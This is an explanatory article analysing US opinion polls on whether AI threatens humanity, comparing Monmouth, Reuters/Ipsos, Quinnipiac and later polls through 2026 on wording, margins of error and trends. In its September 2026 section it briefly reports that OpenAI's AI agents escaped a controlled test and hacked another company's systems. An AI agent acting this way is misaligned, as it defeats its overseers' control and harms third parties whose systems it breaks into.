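# Reuters/Ipsos, Monmouth and Quinnipiac polls on whether AI threatens humanity

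## What did the 2023 polls ask, and what did they find?

In the first half of 2023, three American pollsters asked national samples of adults whether artificial intelligence (AI) endangers humanity. Monmouth University asked in January, Ipsos asked in early May for the news agency Reuters, and Quinnipiac University asked a few days later. In each poll, more than half of respondents gave the worried answer (55% for Monmouth, 61% for Reuters/Ipsos and 54% for Quinnipiac). The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023), a news report on the Quinnipiac result, described the previous week's Reuters/Ipsos poll as similar. The results are less comparable than the percentages make them look, because the pollsters asked different questions and recruited respondents in different ways.

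Pollsters were asking whether AI endangers human survival, civilisation or humanity's future before today's chatbots existed. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a research group's running catalogue, includes a 2017 Morning Consult poll in which 50% agreed that AI is humanity's greatest existential threat and 31% disagreed. Monmouth had asked a similar question in 2015, so it is the only one of the three pollsters whose 2023 result can be compared with an earlier one of its own.

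### The pollsters and their samples

Ipsos, founded in France in 1975, is one of the largest market research companies in the world. Its American arm ran the May 2023 poll for Thomson Reuters, the parent company of the news agency. Monmouth University, in New Jersey, paid for its poll and conducted it through its polling institute. Quinnipiac University, in Connecticut, began polling as a class project in 1988, went national in 2001 and pays the whole cost itself, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *About* page. None of these organisations campaigns on AI, so all three polls count as independent.

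Monmouth and Quinnipiac polled by telephone, and each aimed for a probability sample, which is drawn at random so that the pollster knows each person's chance of selection. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Methodology* describes its usual procedure. A computer generates telephone numbers at random, so unlisted numbers can be included. Live interviewers call landlines and mobile phones, and they try an unanswered number at least three times. The pollster then weights the answers, counting some respondents more than others, so that the sample matches census figures for gender, age, education, race and region. In January 2023, Monmouth's interviewers reached 281 people on landlines and 524 on mobile phones. Most of the numbers came from random dialling, but 152 came from a list and 84 belonged to people who had taken part in earlier Monmouth polls.

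Random selection lets a pollster calculate the margin of error, which is how far chance alone would normally move a percentage. At the customary 95% confidence level, if the pollster repeated the survey many times, about 95 results in 100 would fall within that margin of the figure for the whole population. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin is at most 98 divided by the square root of *n* percentage points. By that formula, the margin for Monmouth's 805 respondents would be ±3.5 points.

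Monmouth's published margin of error, ±5.7 points, allows for the design effect, the loss of precision that comes mainly from weighting. A simple random sample of about 300 people would have the same margin. Quinnipiac's published ±2.3 leaves out the design effect and applies the formula for a simple random sample to 1,819 people. For a poll of similar size that December, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2023) included the design effect and gave a margin of ±3.0. The published margins therefore exaggerate how much less precise Monmouth's poll was than Quinnipiac's.

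Ipsos, by contrast, drew its 4,415 respondents from its own online panel, from partners' panels and from "river" sampling, which recruits people as they browse the web. People opt in to panels of this kind, so the chance that a given American will end up in the sample is unknown. In the topline, the document that gives a poll's exact questions and overall percentages, Ipsos (2023) therefore notes that margins of error do not apply to such polls and reports a credibility interval instead. This is a range calculated from a statistical model, and its accuracy depends on the model's assumptions. The main one is that panel members, once weighted, answer as other Americans would. The Ipsos sample is five times as large as Monmouth's, but that does not make it five times as trustworthy, because interviewing more panel members narrows the interval without making this assumption any safer.

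Telephone polls have a related weakness, since they miss people who refuse the call and pollsters have to compensate by weighting the answers they do get. None of these margins of error covers the effect of a question's wording.

| Poll | Interviews, 2023 | Adults and method | Published margin | With design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth | 26–30 January | 805, telephone | ±5.7 | already included |
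| Reuters/Ipsos | 9–15 May | 4,415, online panels | ±1.8 (credibility interval) | ±3.3 |
| Quinnipiac | 18–22 May | 1,819, telephone | ±2.3 | about ±3.0, judging by its December poll |

The Ipsos adjustment is cautious. Ipsos gives a design effect of 1.5, and the usual correction, multiplying by the square root of the design effect, would widen 1.8 points to about 2.2, well short of 3.3. The difference doesn't change the interpretation of the AI results.

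### Monmouth's question and the rise since 2015

In January 2023, interviewers for the Monmouth University Poll asked 805 respondents how worried they were that "machines with artificial intelligence could eventually pose a threat to the existence of ...". Of these, 25% were very worried, 30% somewhat worried, 28% not too worried and 16% not at all worried. Almost nobody volunteered that they did not know.

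The first two answers add up to the 55% that Monmouth reported as a majority. The margin of error was 5.7 points, so the true share could have been as low as 49%, and a majority is likely but not certain. The question also measures worry, not how likely people think the danger is, so someone who thinks it unlikely but terrible could answer "somewhat worried."

Monmouth had asked 1,005 adults the same question between 30 March and 2 April 2015. In that poll, 44% were worried (16% very and 28% somewhat), and 55% were not too worried or not at all worried. Eight years later, the two totals had almost exactly reversed. The share who were very worried rose from 16% to 25% and the share who were not at all worried fell from 27% to 16%, while the middle answers hardly changed.

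Is a rise of 11 points more than chance would produce? Both polls carry sampling error, and the margin for the difference between them is larger than the margin for either. For two separate samples, the rule is to square the two margins, add them and take the square root. The 2015 release gives ±3.1, so:

√(3.1² + 5.7²) ≈ 6.5 points

An 11-point rise is well outside that. There is a complication, though. Monmouth describes the 2015 margin as unadjusted for sample design, while the 2023 margin includes the adjustment, so the sum mixes two kinds of figure. In 2023 the adjustment multiplied the simple margin by about 1.65. If weighting cost as much precision in 2015, the earlier margin becomes 5.1 points, and the margin for the difference becomes:

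√(5.1² + 5.7²) ≈ 7.6 points

The rise clears this stricter bar too, and so does the nine-point growth in the "very worried" group taken alone.

A second reason to believe that fear about survival rose is that answers to Monmouth's other questions about AI's harms changed little. The share who thought that machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy was 72% in 2015 and 73% in 2023. The share who expected them to hurt quality of life went from 54% to 56%, and answers to a broader question on whether AI would do more harm or good also barely changed. If Monmouth had happened to reach gloomier people in 2023, these figures would probably have risen too.

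Worry that AI threatens human existence grew during years when AI became much more familiar. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about recent developments rose from 12% to 35%, and by January 2023 six in ten had heard of ChatGPT or similar products. Yet in both years, people who had heard a lot were about as worried as people who had heard little or nothing. Worry rose in both groups, so the increase did not happen merely because more people had heard a lot about AI.

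Age made more difference in 2023, when 46% of adults aged 18 to 34 were worried, compared with 55% of those aged 35 to 54 and 61% of those aged 55 and over. (Monmouth's release describes concern as decreasing with age, but its figures show an increase.) In 2015 the figures for the same groups were closer together, at 42%, 43% and 49%, and education divided people far more: 54% of those with a high school education or less were worried, compared with 28% of college graduates. These figures suggest that most of the growth in worry came from people aged 35 and over.

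That last inference is tentative, because each age group is only a slice of a modest sample. Monmouth found a 15-point difference between the youngest and oldest groups in 2023. If the groups' shares of the interviews matched their shares of the population, the margin of error for that difference would be about 14 points. The four-point rise among the young could easily be sampling error.

### The Reuters/Ipsos statement and its headline

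Monmouth conducted its interviews early in a busy few months for AI. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in late 2022, drew more than 100 million users in two months, according to Business Insider. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter, signed by Elon Musk and others, calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development. On 16 May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for regulation in testimony to a Senate panel.

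Ipsos finished its interviews on 15 May, the day before Altman spoke, so the hearing cannot have affected the answers. It may have affected how much attention the poll received, since Reuters published the results on 17 May.

The AI questions were a small part of a long survey about the 2024 presidential primaries and the federal debt ceiling. Ipsos asked respondents how far they agreed with a series of statements, including "The uncontrollable effects of artificial intelligence (AI) could be so harmful that it may ...". 26% agreed strongly and 35% agreed somewhat, a total of 61%. Another 22% disagreed (15% somewhat and 7% strongly), and 17% did not know.

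Reuters ran the story under the headline *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023), but respondents had agreed to a much weaker statement, and more than half of the 61% agreed only somewhat. The headline drops the statement's hedges, "could" and "may". The statement also concerns AI's uncontrollable effects rather than AI in general, and it presupposes that such effects exist. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred could consistently agree with it, as could someone who thought AI would most likely turn out well if somebody kept it under control. Neither believes the headline's unqualified claim that AI threatens humanity's future.

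The body of the Reuters story was more careful in places. Its first sentence described AI's growth as something that "could put the future of humanity at risk", which is close to what Ipsos asked. Further down, the story described the same 61% as believing that AI could threaten civilisation, and then that it poses risks to humanity. Other outlets used stronger wording. The Washington Examiner's *Majority sees artificial intelligence as a threat to humanity, new poll shows* described most Americans as "convinced" that AI could threaten civilisation, even though 17% did not know and the largest single group agreed somewhat. Even the prose summary of the results that AI Impacts quotes changes "may risk" to "would risk".

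The survey's other AI questions help clarify what the 61% meant by their answer. Most respondents (68%) were very or somewhat concerned about the increased use of AI. Two thirds (67%) agreed that AI will have unpredictable consequences that people will ultimately not be able to control, while 18% disagreed. Fewer (52%) agreed that AI is bad for humanity, and 29% disagreed. Since 61% agreed that AI's uncontrollable effects may put humankind's future at risk, at least 9% of respondents accepted that statement but did not agree that AI is bad for humanity.

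The Reuters story also ranked crime and the economy above AI as worries, citing 77% support for more police funding and 82% worry about the risk of a recession. Neither figure measures everyday worry. The story again left out a condition, since in the Ipsos topline the 82% were concerned about a recession *if* Congress and the White House failed to agree and the government defaulted on its debt. The 77% were more likely to back a presidential candidate who favoured increasing police funding.

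A fairer comparison comes from the list in which Ipsos asked about concern over AI itself, because the answer options were the same for every item:

| How concerned are you about... | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| The 2024 presidential election | 41% | 73% |
| The US defaulting on its debt | 34% | 69% |
| The increased use of AI | 33% | 68% |
| Gun violence hurting oneself or one's family | 34% | 66% |
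| A surge of immigration after the end of Title 42, a border restriction | 36% | 65% |

AI ranks in the middle of the total column and last in the "very concerned" column, though most of the gaps are too small to mean much. When a pollster raised the subject in May 2023, Americans were about as concerned about AI as about the other items on the list.

A majority of every group for which Reuters or Ipsos published a total agreed with the statement about humankind's future, though Trump voters and Republicans were somewhat more likely to agree. Reuters reported that 70% of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2020 agreed, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's voters. In the topline, 67% of Republicans agreed, compared with 59% of Democrats and 60% of independents. For religious groups, Reuters reported only the share who strongly agreed, which was 32% of Evangelical Christians and 24% of non-Evangelical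 Christians.

Responding to the finding, Landon Klein, director of US policy at the Future of Life Institute, told Reuters that the public's view was consistent with the need to take action, and compared the moment to the start of the nuclear era. Sebastian Thrun, a Stanford computer scientist who founded Google's research laboratory Google X, called the concerns legitimate but thought the discussion was missing the reasons for building AI.

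### Danger or benefit: the Quinnipiac result

Quinnipiac began calling on 18 May, the day after Reuters published, and released its results on 24 May. It too asked only a little about AI, in a survey mostly about Trump, Biden and the debt ceiling. The Quinnipiac University Poll has since run a separate poll on AI, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The 2023 release, which the local blog Only In Bridgeport republished, reports that 54% of Americans think AI "poses a danger to humanity", while 31% think "it will benefit humanity". The remaining 15% are in neither group. The quoted phrases are the pollster's summary of the answers, not the question as interviewers read it out, so little can be concluded from their exact wording.

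News reports differed from even that summary. Within a few lines, The Hill described AI as something that "could threaten" humanity, that could be dangerous for it, and that 54% of Americans think "will threaten" it. Tim Malloy, Quinnipiac's polling analyst, used more dramatic language, offering a choice between "a force for good" and "a vehicle of destruction".

Quinnipiac describes its result as setting a danger against a benefit, which neither Monmouth's question about the human race nor the Ipsos statement about humankind's future did. "Poses a danger" is firmer than Monmouth's "could eventually pose" or the double hedge in the Ipsos statement. But "a danger to humanity" is vaguer about what might happen than Monmouth's wording, which named the existence of the human race. A Quinnipiac respondent might have had extinction in mind, or mass unemployment, or a flood of false information.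 The drop from 61% in the Ipsos poll to 54% in Quinnipiac's therefore doesn't show that public concern eased in the week after Altman's testimony, because the polls asked different questions, one through online panels and the other by telephone.

Most respondents with jobs did not seem very worried about losing them to AI. Of this group, 24% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their own work obsolete, and 55% were not concerned at all. Many people evidently saw AI as a danger to humanity but not to their own jobs.

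Quinnipiac's release gives no percentages by age for the danger question, but Malloy said Americans lean "hands down" towards the more pessimistic view "with the exception of the youngest". That agrees with Monmouth's January poll, in which adults under 35 were the only age group with fewer than half worried.

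## Has worry grown since 2023?

Americans have become gloomier about AI since 2023, and most of the change seems to have come after the spring of 2025. It is harder to tell whether more of them now fear for human survival, because pollsters have rarely repeated their 2023 questions. Two results show a trend only if the pollster asked the same question of people recruited in the same way. Ipsos has come close to doing this with its statement about humankind's future. Quinnipiac has asked about the subject again in different words, and Monmouth appears not to have asked about it again.

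Widespread worry also predates ChatGPT. In the 2017 Morning Consult poll, half agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat, and in a 2019 HarrisX poll for ScottRasmussen.com, 57% of voters saw a threat to the human race. The rise from these figures to the 61% in Reuters/Ipsos's 2023 poll may not reflect growing worry, because the three pollsters asked different questions. Someone could accept that AI "may risk" humankind's future but reject the 2017 statement because they thought nuclear war or climate change was a greater threat. The 2019 figure also describes voters, while Ipsos sampled all adults.

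### The Reuters/Ipsos statements two years later

Between 13 and 18 August 2025, Ipsos polled 4,446 adults for Reuters, almost exactly as many as in May 2023, and asked again about three of the earlier statements. The 2025 figures below come from Government Technology's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity?*, and the last column is 100 minus the sum of both answers.

| Statement | Agree, 2023 → 2025 | Disagree, 2023 → 2025 | Neither, 2023 → 2025 |
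|---|---|---|---|
| AI may risk humankind's future | 61% → 58% | 22% → 20% | 17% → 22% |
| AI is bad for humanity | 52% → 47% | 29% → 31% | 19% → 22% |
| AI will have uncontrollable consequences | 67% → 67% | 18% → 14% | 15% → 19% |

Agreement did not rise on any of the three statements. The drop on humankind's future is small enough to be chance. If each poll has a margin of about 2.2 points, which is the 2023 credibility interval with the usual correction for weighting, the margin for the difference between the two polls is about 3.1 points. The five-point drop on "bad for humanity" is more likely to be real, since it exceeds even the 4.7-point margin from Ipsos's more cautious adjustment. On all three statements, more people declined to take a side than in 2023.

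The comparison between the 58% and the 61% is imperfect because the two polls may have used different wording and different panels. The magazine's version of the humankind statement, "AI could risk the future of humankind", is shorter than the one Ipsos used in 2023 and omits the reference to uncontrollable effects. If Ipsos itself shortened the statement, respondents in the two polls answered slightly different questions. A change of panel alone could also move a figure by a few points. Neither problem is likely to have hidden a large increase in fear.

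In August 2025, more respondents worried about some particular harms than about humankind's future. Of those polled, 77% worried about political chaos caused by US rivals, 71% about permanent job losses, and 66% about the replacement of in-person relationships. About as many worried about AI's demand for electricity (61%) as about humankind's future.

Monmouth would have been the best source for a trend, since it asked whether AI threatens the human race in both 2015 and 2023. But the university announced in March 2025 that it would close its polling institute that summer, so Monmouth is unlikely to ask the question again.

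### More harm than good

Quinnipiac's best series since 2023 concerns everyday life. In April 2025 the Quinnipiac University Poll asked 1,562 adults whether, in their day-to-day lives, AI would do more good than harm or more harm than good. It asked again in March and September 2026:

| | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| More good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |
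| No opinion | 18% | 11% | 13% |

The 11-point rise between April 2025 and March 2026 is far larger than chance would normally produce. The margin of error for the difference is about 4.5 points, after correcting for the fact that Quinnipiac's 2025 margin (±2.5) leaves out the design effect and its March 2026 margin (±3.3) includes it. Much of the rise could have come from people who previously had no opinion, since their share fell by seven points, while the optimists' share fell by four. The two-point change from March to September 2026 is well within sampling error.

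Only one of Quinnipiac's AI questions can be traced back to its May 2023 poll, and it is about respondents' own jobs. In 2023, 24% of employed people were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete. That share was 21% in April 2025, which Quinnipiac called essentially unchanged, and rose to 30% in March 2026. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of all adults who expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, and the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%.

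People were also using AI more. The Quinnipiac University Poll found in March 2026 that 51% of respondents had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about, up from 37% a year earlier. In both years, about three quarters trusted AI-generated information only some of the time or hardly ever.

Quinnipiac's 2025 and 2026 results on medicine could be mistaken for a trend, but the question changed. In April 2025, 59% thought AI would do more good than harm in "medical advances". In March 2026, 43% thought so about "health care". Health care includes insurance decisions and contact with doctors as well as new treatments, so the change of subject may explain much of the 16-point gap. Quinnipiac's 2026 release compares the daily-life and education results with the previous year's but makes no such comparison for health care.

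A repeated survey of Americans by Gallup and Bentley University shows similar timing. Attitudes to AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults (Gallup, 2026). None of these series measures fear of extinction, but they make it unlikely that worry about AI has risen steadily since 2023.

### The news of September 2026

Several pollsters polled on the subject in the second half of September 2026, when the dangers of AI were unusually prominent in the news. Over the summer, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a controlled test and hacked into the systems of another company, Hugging Face (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds*, 2026). In September, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic resigned publicly and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger,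 another Anthropic scientist, then put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading companies to slow down together, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the idea.

*Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports the results of an online Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, conducted from 17 to 20 September. Of those polled, 69% had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight, and 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm to society. Slowing AI development would be a good thing, 55% thought, while 13% thought it would be bad. Asked what mattered more for the United States, 73% chose developing AI safely and responsibly and 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world.

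In the same poll, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% a positive one. The other half were unsure or did not answer. Reuters described the 39% as the highest figure since Ipsos began asking in March, but the three-point rise from August's 36% could be chance, since the poll's margin of error is about three points. Lange's story does not include the 2023 statement about humankind's future, so the 58% from August 2025 appears to be the latest result.

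The September news may have made people more afraid for human survival without changing their view of AI as a whole. Quinnipiac polled people from 24 to 27 September, after all these events, and found that the balance of opinion on whether AI does more harm or good in daily life was the same as in March. General pessimism about AI had increased earlier.

### Quinnipiac's question about human survival

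The Quinnipiac University Poll interviewed 1,202 adults for its September 2026 release, with a margin of error of ±3.5 percentage points. It found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all.

Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Just over half (52%) chose human misuse, 33% chose autonomous agents, 2% volunteered that neither would happen and 12% gave no opinion. Someone who chose misuse may also fear autonomous agents, so the 33% does not include everyone who fears AI acting alone. But the answers suggest that the 73% should not be read as fear of AI escaping human control, since a respondent thinking of a terrorist who uses AI to design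 a virus could also be concerned about human survival.

Most respondents wanted limits on the technology:

- 91% thought it important that the United States establish guardrails for AI systems, including 74% who thought it very important.
- 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it.
- Given four options on pace, 30% said companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated and 47% said they should slow down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other options or gave no answer.
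- 81% put safety ahead of the pursuit of innovation, according to Claims Journal.

Support for safety standards is more informative than support for guardrails, because Quinnipiac's question about standards mentioned a downside. "Guardrails" could mean almost anything, and few people would object to them in the abstract. Respondents had little faith in AI companies to act unprompted, and 74% had little or no trust in their leaders. Most respondents (69%) also said it was important to stay ahead of China.

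### Why 54% and 73% do not make a trend

Quinnipiac's 2023 and 2026 polls don't clearly show whether worry has grown, because the questions were different. In May 2023, 54% of Americans thought AI posed a danger to humanity, in a question that set danger against benefit. The September 2026 figure, from a question about degrees of concern over a potential threat, was 73%. Although that is 19 points higher and both polls used the same telephone methods, someone who expects AI to cure diseases and also sees a small chance of catastrophe could have chosen "benefit" in 2023 and "somewhat concerned" in 2026 without changing their mind.

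The 2023 and 2026 results can't be meaningfully compared, because no answer offered in 2026 corresponds to the 2023 choice of danger over benefit. Even the direction of the supposed trend depends on which 2026 answers one counts. The figure rises from 54% to 73% if one combines "very" and "somewhat" concerned, but falls from 54% to 38% if one counts only the very concerned.

Monmouth's January 2023 question is a closer match, since it also concerned a threat to human existence and offered four degrees of worry. 25% of respondents were very worried and 30% somewhat worried, a total of 55%. Quinnipiac's 2026 figures are 18 points higher for the total and 13 points higher for the most worried. Both differences exceed the margin of error for the change between polls, about 6.7 points, and are too large to attribute to chance.

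Wording might explain the gap between the Quinnipiac and Monmouth results. "Concerned" is milder than "worried", and people may be readier to say it. Earlier Quinnipiac polls found that 80% were concerned about AI in general (March 2026) and 86% about political leaders using AI to spread fake or misleading information (April 2025), so high totals are normal for its questions about concern. The comparison with Monmouth is still the best evidence that fear for human survival has grown since 2023. Agreement with the Reuters/Ipsos statement had not increased by August 2025, so most of any growth probably came after that.

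The September Reuters/Ipsos poll, which came out eight days before Quinnipiac's, also found 73%, but on a different question. Ipsos measured worry about whether companies had done enough to prevent "serious harm to society", which could mean unemployment, fraud or cyberattacks. Reuters' headline replaced that phrase with "disaster", which makes the two results look more alike than they are. A person could think the companies careless without fearing for human survival, or fear for it while believing the companies are doing all they can.

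### Other polls from the same weeks

Public First polled 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Anadolu described the total as about two thirds, but the three answers add up to 63%, the figure in the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Without the "moderate" answers, the total is 37%. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reported that 22% saw a very small risk or none.

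The 17% calls for some caution because "almost certain" could mean that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, or only that it almost certainly could. The question does improve on Quinnipiac's by having people rate the size of the risk rather than their feelings about it. Politico also asked about AI leaders' own warnings. About half of respondents thought the leaders were sincere, and 26% thought they were marketing their products.

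CBS News and the AP-NORC Center, a joint venture of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked related questions. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026), published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people, which is a much less extreme outcome than destroying humanity. AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel about the speed of AI development between 24 and 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. The Associated Press story on the poll, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), adds that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

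| Poll | Interviews, September 2026 | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 | Whether companies have done enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worry they have not |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 | Future AI potentially threatening human survival | 73% concerned |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast |

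These polls suggest that worry was widespread in September 2026. They can't show how much of it was new, because none of the four results in the table repeats a question from 2023, and all four pollsters interviewed people during the same two weeks of alarming news. A month later, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported another gloomy result from an ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, though it concerned AI's effect on society rather than human survival.

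Support for slowing AI development varied with the choices offered. Politico's respondents preferred a pause to continued development by 48% to 31%, a smaller lead than slowing down had in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. CBS News and Quinnipiac both found that respondents preferred slowing development to stopping it. Few respondents wanted faster development in any poll that asked about it.

Party differences have changed more clearly than the overall level of fear. In 2023, 70% of Donald Trump's voters agreed with the Reuters/Ipsos statement, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's. In Politico's 2026 poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump's. Gaps between parties are safer to compare than totals because both parties' supporters answered the same question in each poll, though some wordings may still appeal more to one side. Other 2026 polls also found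 more worry among Democrats. In March, Quinnipiac found 49% of Democrats very concerned about AI, compared with 28% of Republicans. In September, 76% of Democrats told AP-NORC that AI was developing too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans. Trump's own dismissal of the danger may have reassured some Republicans and alarmed some Democrats. Even so, the fear is not exclusive to one party, as the 17% who answered "almost certain" in Politico's poll were evenly split between Harris and Trump voters.

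## How much does the answer depend on the wording?

In the first half of 2023, 61% of Americans agreed that AI may put humankind's future at risk, 22% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years, and 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of extinction. These results are compatible because each came from a different kind of question. The wording matters enough that no single percentage can represent how many Americans think AI threatens humanity.

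### Agreeing, choosing and rating

The headline results of 2023 came from three question formats. Ipsos asked whether respondents agreed with a statement (61% did), Quinnipiac asked them to choose between danger and benefit (54% chose danger), and Monmouth asked how worried they were (55% were very or somewhat worried).

Agree/disagree questions are prone to acquiescence, the tendency of some respondents to agree with whatever statement they are given. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser measured it in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). They divided a national sample at random and found that 60% of one group agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime. In another group, 57% agreed that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. A third group had to choose between the two, and 46% blamed individuals, 14 points fewer than in the first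 group.

An effect of that size would cut the Ipsos result from 61% to about 47%, but other answers from 2023 suggest a smaller effect. Ipsos also asked whether AI is bad for humanity, which is close to what Quinnipiac asked. Of those who took a side, 64% gave the pessimistic answer in both polls (52% against 29% for Ipsos, 54% against 31% for Quinnipiac). If acquiescence had added many points, the Ipsos share should have been clearly higher, unless a difference between online panels and telephone samples offset the effect. The 61% probably exceeds Quinnipiac's 54% mainly because the hedged Ipsos statement was easier to agree with.

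Other Ipsos polls listed by AI Impacts give mixed evidence. In April 2023, 39% agreed that AI would create new jobs to make up for those lost and 39% disagreed, so respondents did not agree with every statement. But the format may have mattered a lot for questions about trust in AI companies. In April, when Ipsos offered a scale, 23% trusted companies a great deal or somewhat to develop AI carefully. In July, 48% agreed with the statement "I trust these tech companies to keep their commitment to responsibly develop AI". Some of that gap must come from the July question's subject, a set of specific promises that companies had just made to the White House.

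A forced-choice question offers two opposed answers and no middle option. This removes the temptation to agree with a statement, but people who think AI is both dangerous and useful have to pick one answer or decline to pick. Quinnipiac's 54% therefore probably includes some who leaned only slightly towards danger.

Monmouth's rating scale avoids both difficulties because it doesn't ask for agreement or make people choose between harm and benefit. But its headline figure of 55% depends on which answers count as worried. It would fall to 25% without the "somewhat worried" and rise to 83% if "not too worried" counted as a little worry. This choice matters even more in some polls commissioned by advocacy groups, which offer more degrees of concern than of unconcern.

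### A middle option

In January 2023 the Monmouth University Poll also asked what effect AI would have on society as a whole, this time offering a middle answer. It found that 41% expected more harm than good, 9% more good than harm, and 46% about equal amounts. When Monmouth asked the same people whether thinking machines would help or hurt quality of life, with no middle option, 34% said help and 56% said hurt. Reported alone, the 9% makes Americans look almost uniformly hostile to AI, which the other answers don't support.

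The same pattern appears in two 2026 polls whose results seem to conflict on how pessimistic Americans are. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which reports a survey with Bentley University, found that 39% thought AI does more harm than good, 9% more good than harm, and 52% equal amounts of both. In Quinnipiac's March poll, a majority expected more harm, but the question offered no middle answer (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026, record of trends).

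The table also includes an April 2023 poll by the research organisation Rethink Priorities.

| Poll | Subject | More harm | Equal | More good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth, January 2023 | Society as a whole | 41% | 46% | 9% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | AI in general | 31% | 19% | 48% |
| Gallup, 2026 | Society in general | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Day-to-day life | 55% | not offered | 34% |

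The share who expect harm is 16 points higher in Quinnipiac's poll than in Gallup's, and the share who expect good is 25 points higher. People who would have chosen "equal" in Gallup's survey may have picked a side in Quinnipiac's, which would raise both shares. The larger rise for good suggests that more of these people lean towards optimism. So a middle option lowers the percentage who expect harm, but it also greatly understates how many people are optimistic.

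The difference in subject may explain part of the gap. Gallup describes its result as about society, while Quinnipiac asked about "your day-to-day life", and people may expect AI to be better for them than for everyone else. Quinnipiac found this pattern on employment, where far more people expected fewer jobs in general than worried about their own. Because Monmouth's two questions also differed in subject, neither comparison isolates the effect of the middle option. A clean test would ask the same question of two random halves of a sample, with the middle option offered to only one half.

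A middle option also affects the trend. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 37% felt both equally and 9% were more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in summer 2023, then barely moved for three years. Quinnipiac asked about concern and excitement separately in March 2026 and found 80% concerned and 35% excited, so many people must feel both.

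The share choosing harm in Gallup's poll was also about the same in 2026 as in 2023, when it was 40%, although it had fallen to 31% by 2025. Quinnipiac's series on daily life began only in April 2025, so some of the rise in pessimism it recorded may have been a rebound from a low point. This weakens the case that Americans are much gloomier about AI than in 2023, at least on questions that let them answer "both".

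Rethink Priorities' result shows that something besides a middle option affects people's answers. Its poll, like Monmouth's, let people say that AI would do equal amounts of harm and good, but 48% expected more good and only 31% more harm. The share expecting more good was 39 points higher than in Monmouth's poll less than three months earlier, far more than sampling error could explain. Rethink Priorities suggested that Monmouth had made AI sound frightening by describing computers able to "think for themselves". The difference could also come from Rethink Priorities' sample, which was drawn from Prolific, an online pool of survey-takers who may be more comfortable with technology than people who answer a telephone poll.

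### Possible or likely?

People can be concerned about something without expecting it to happen. In early April 2023, the polling firm YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would cause the end of the human race. In total, 46% were concerned (19% very and 27% somewhat). Some critics objected that earlier questions in the survey, including one that quoted a warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", might have primed people to worry.

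YouGov then polled 1,000 citizens with a different set of questions. It asked first about human extinction in general and moved the question quoting the warning after the one about AI. It also let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity, and 10% did. Again, 46% were concerned. In the same poll, 44% called extinction from AI at least somewhat likely, but the question had no time limit, so respondents could have been thinking of the very distant future.

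That same month, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction within fixed periods, and found much lower figures. Only 9% thought this at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. The most common answer was "not at all likely". Some people may be embarrassed to admit such a fear, so Rethink also asked respondents how many other Americans they thought shared it. The median guess for the 10-year question was 13%, slightly above the 9% who said so themselves. A few people may have hidden their own fears, or respondents may have overestimated other people's.

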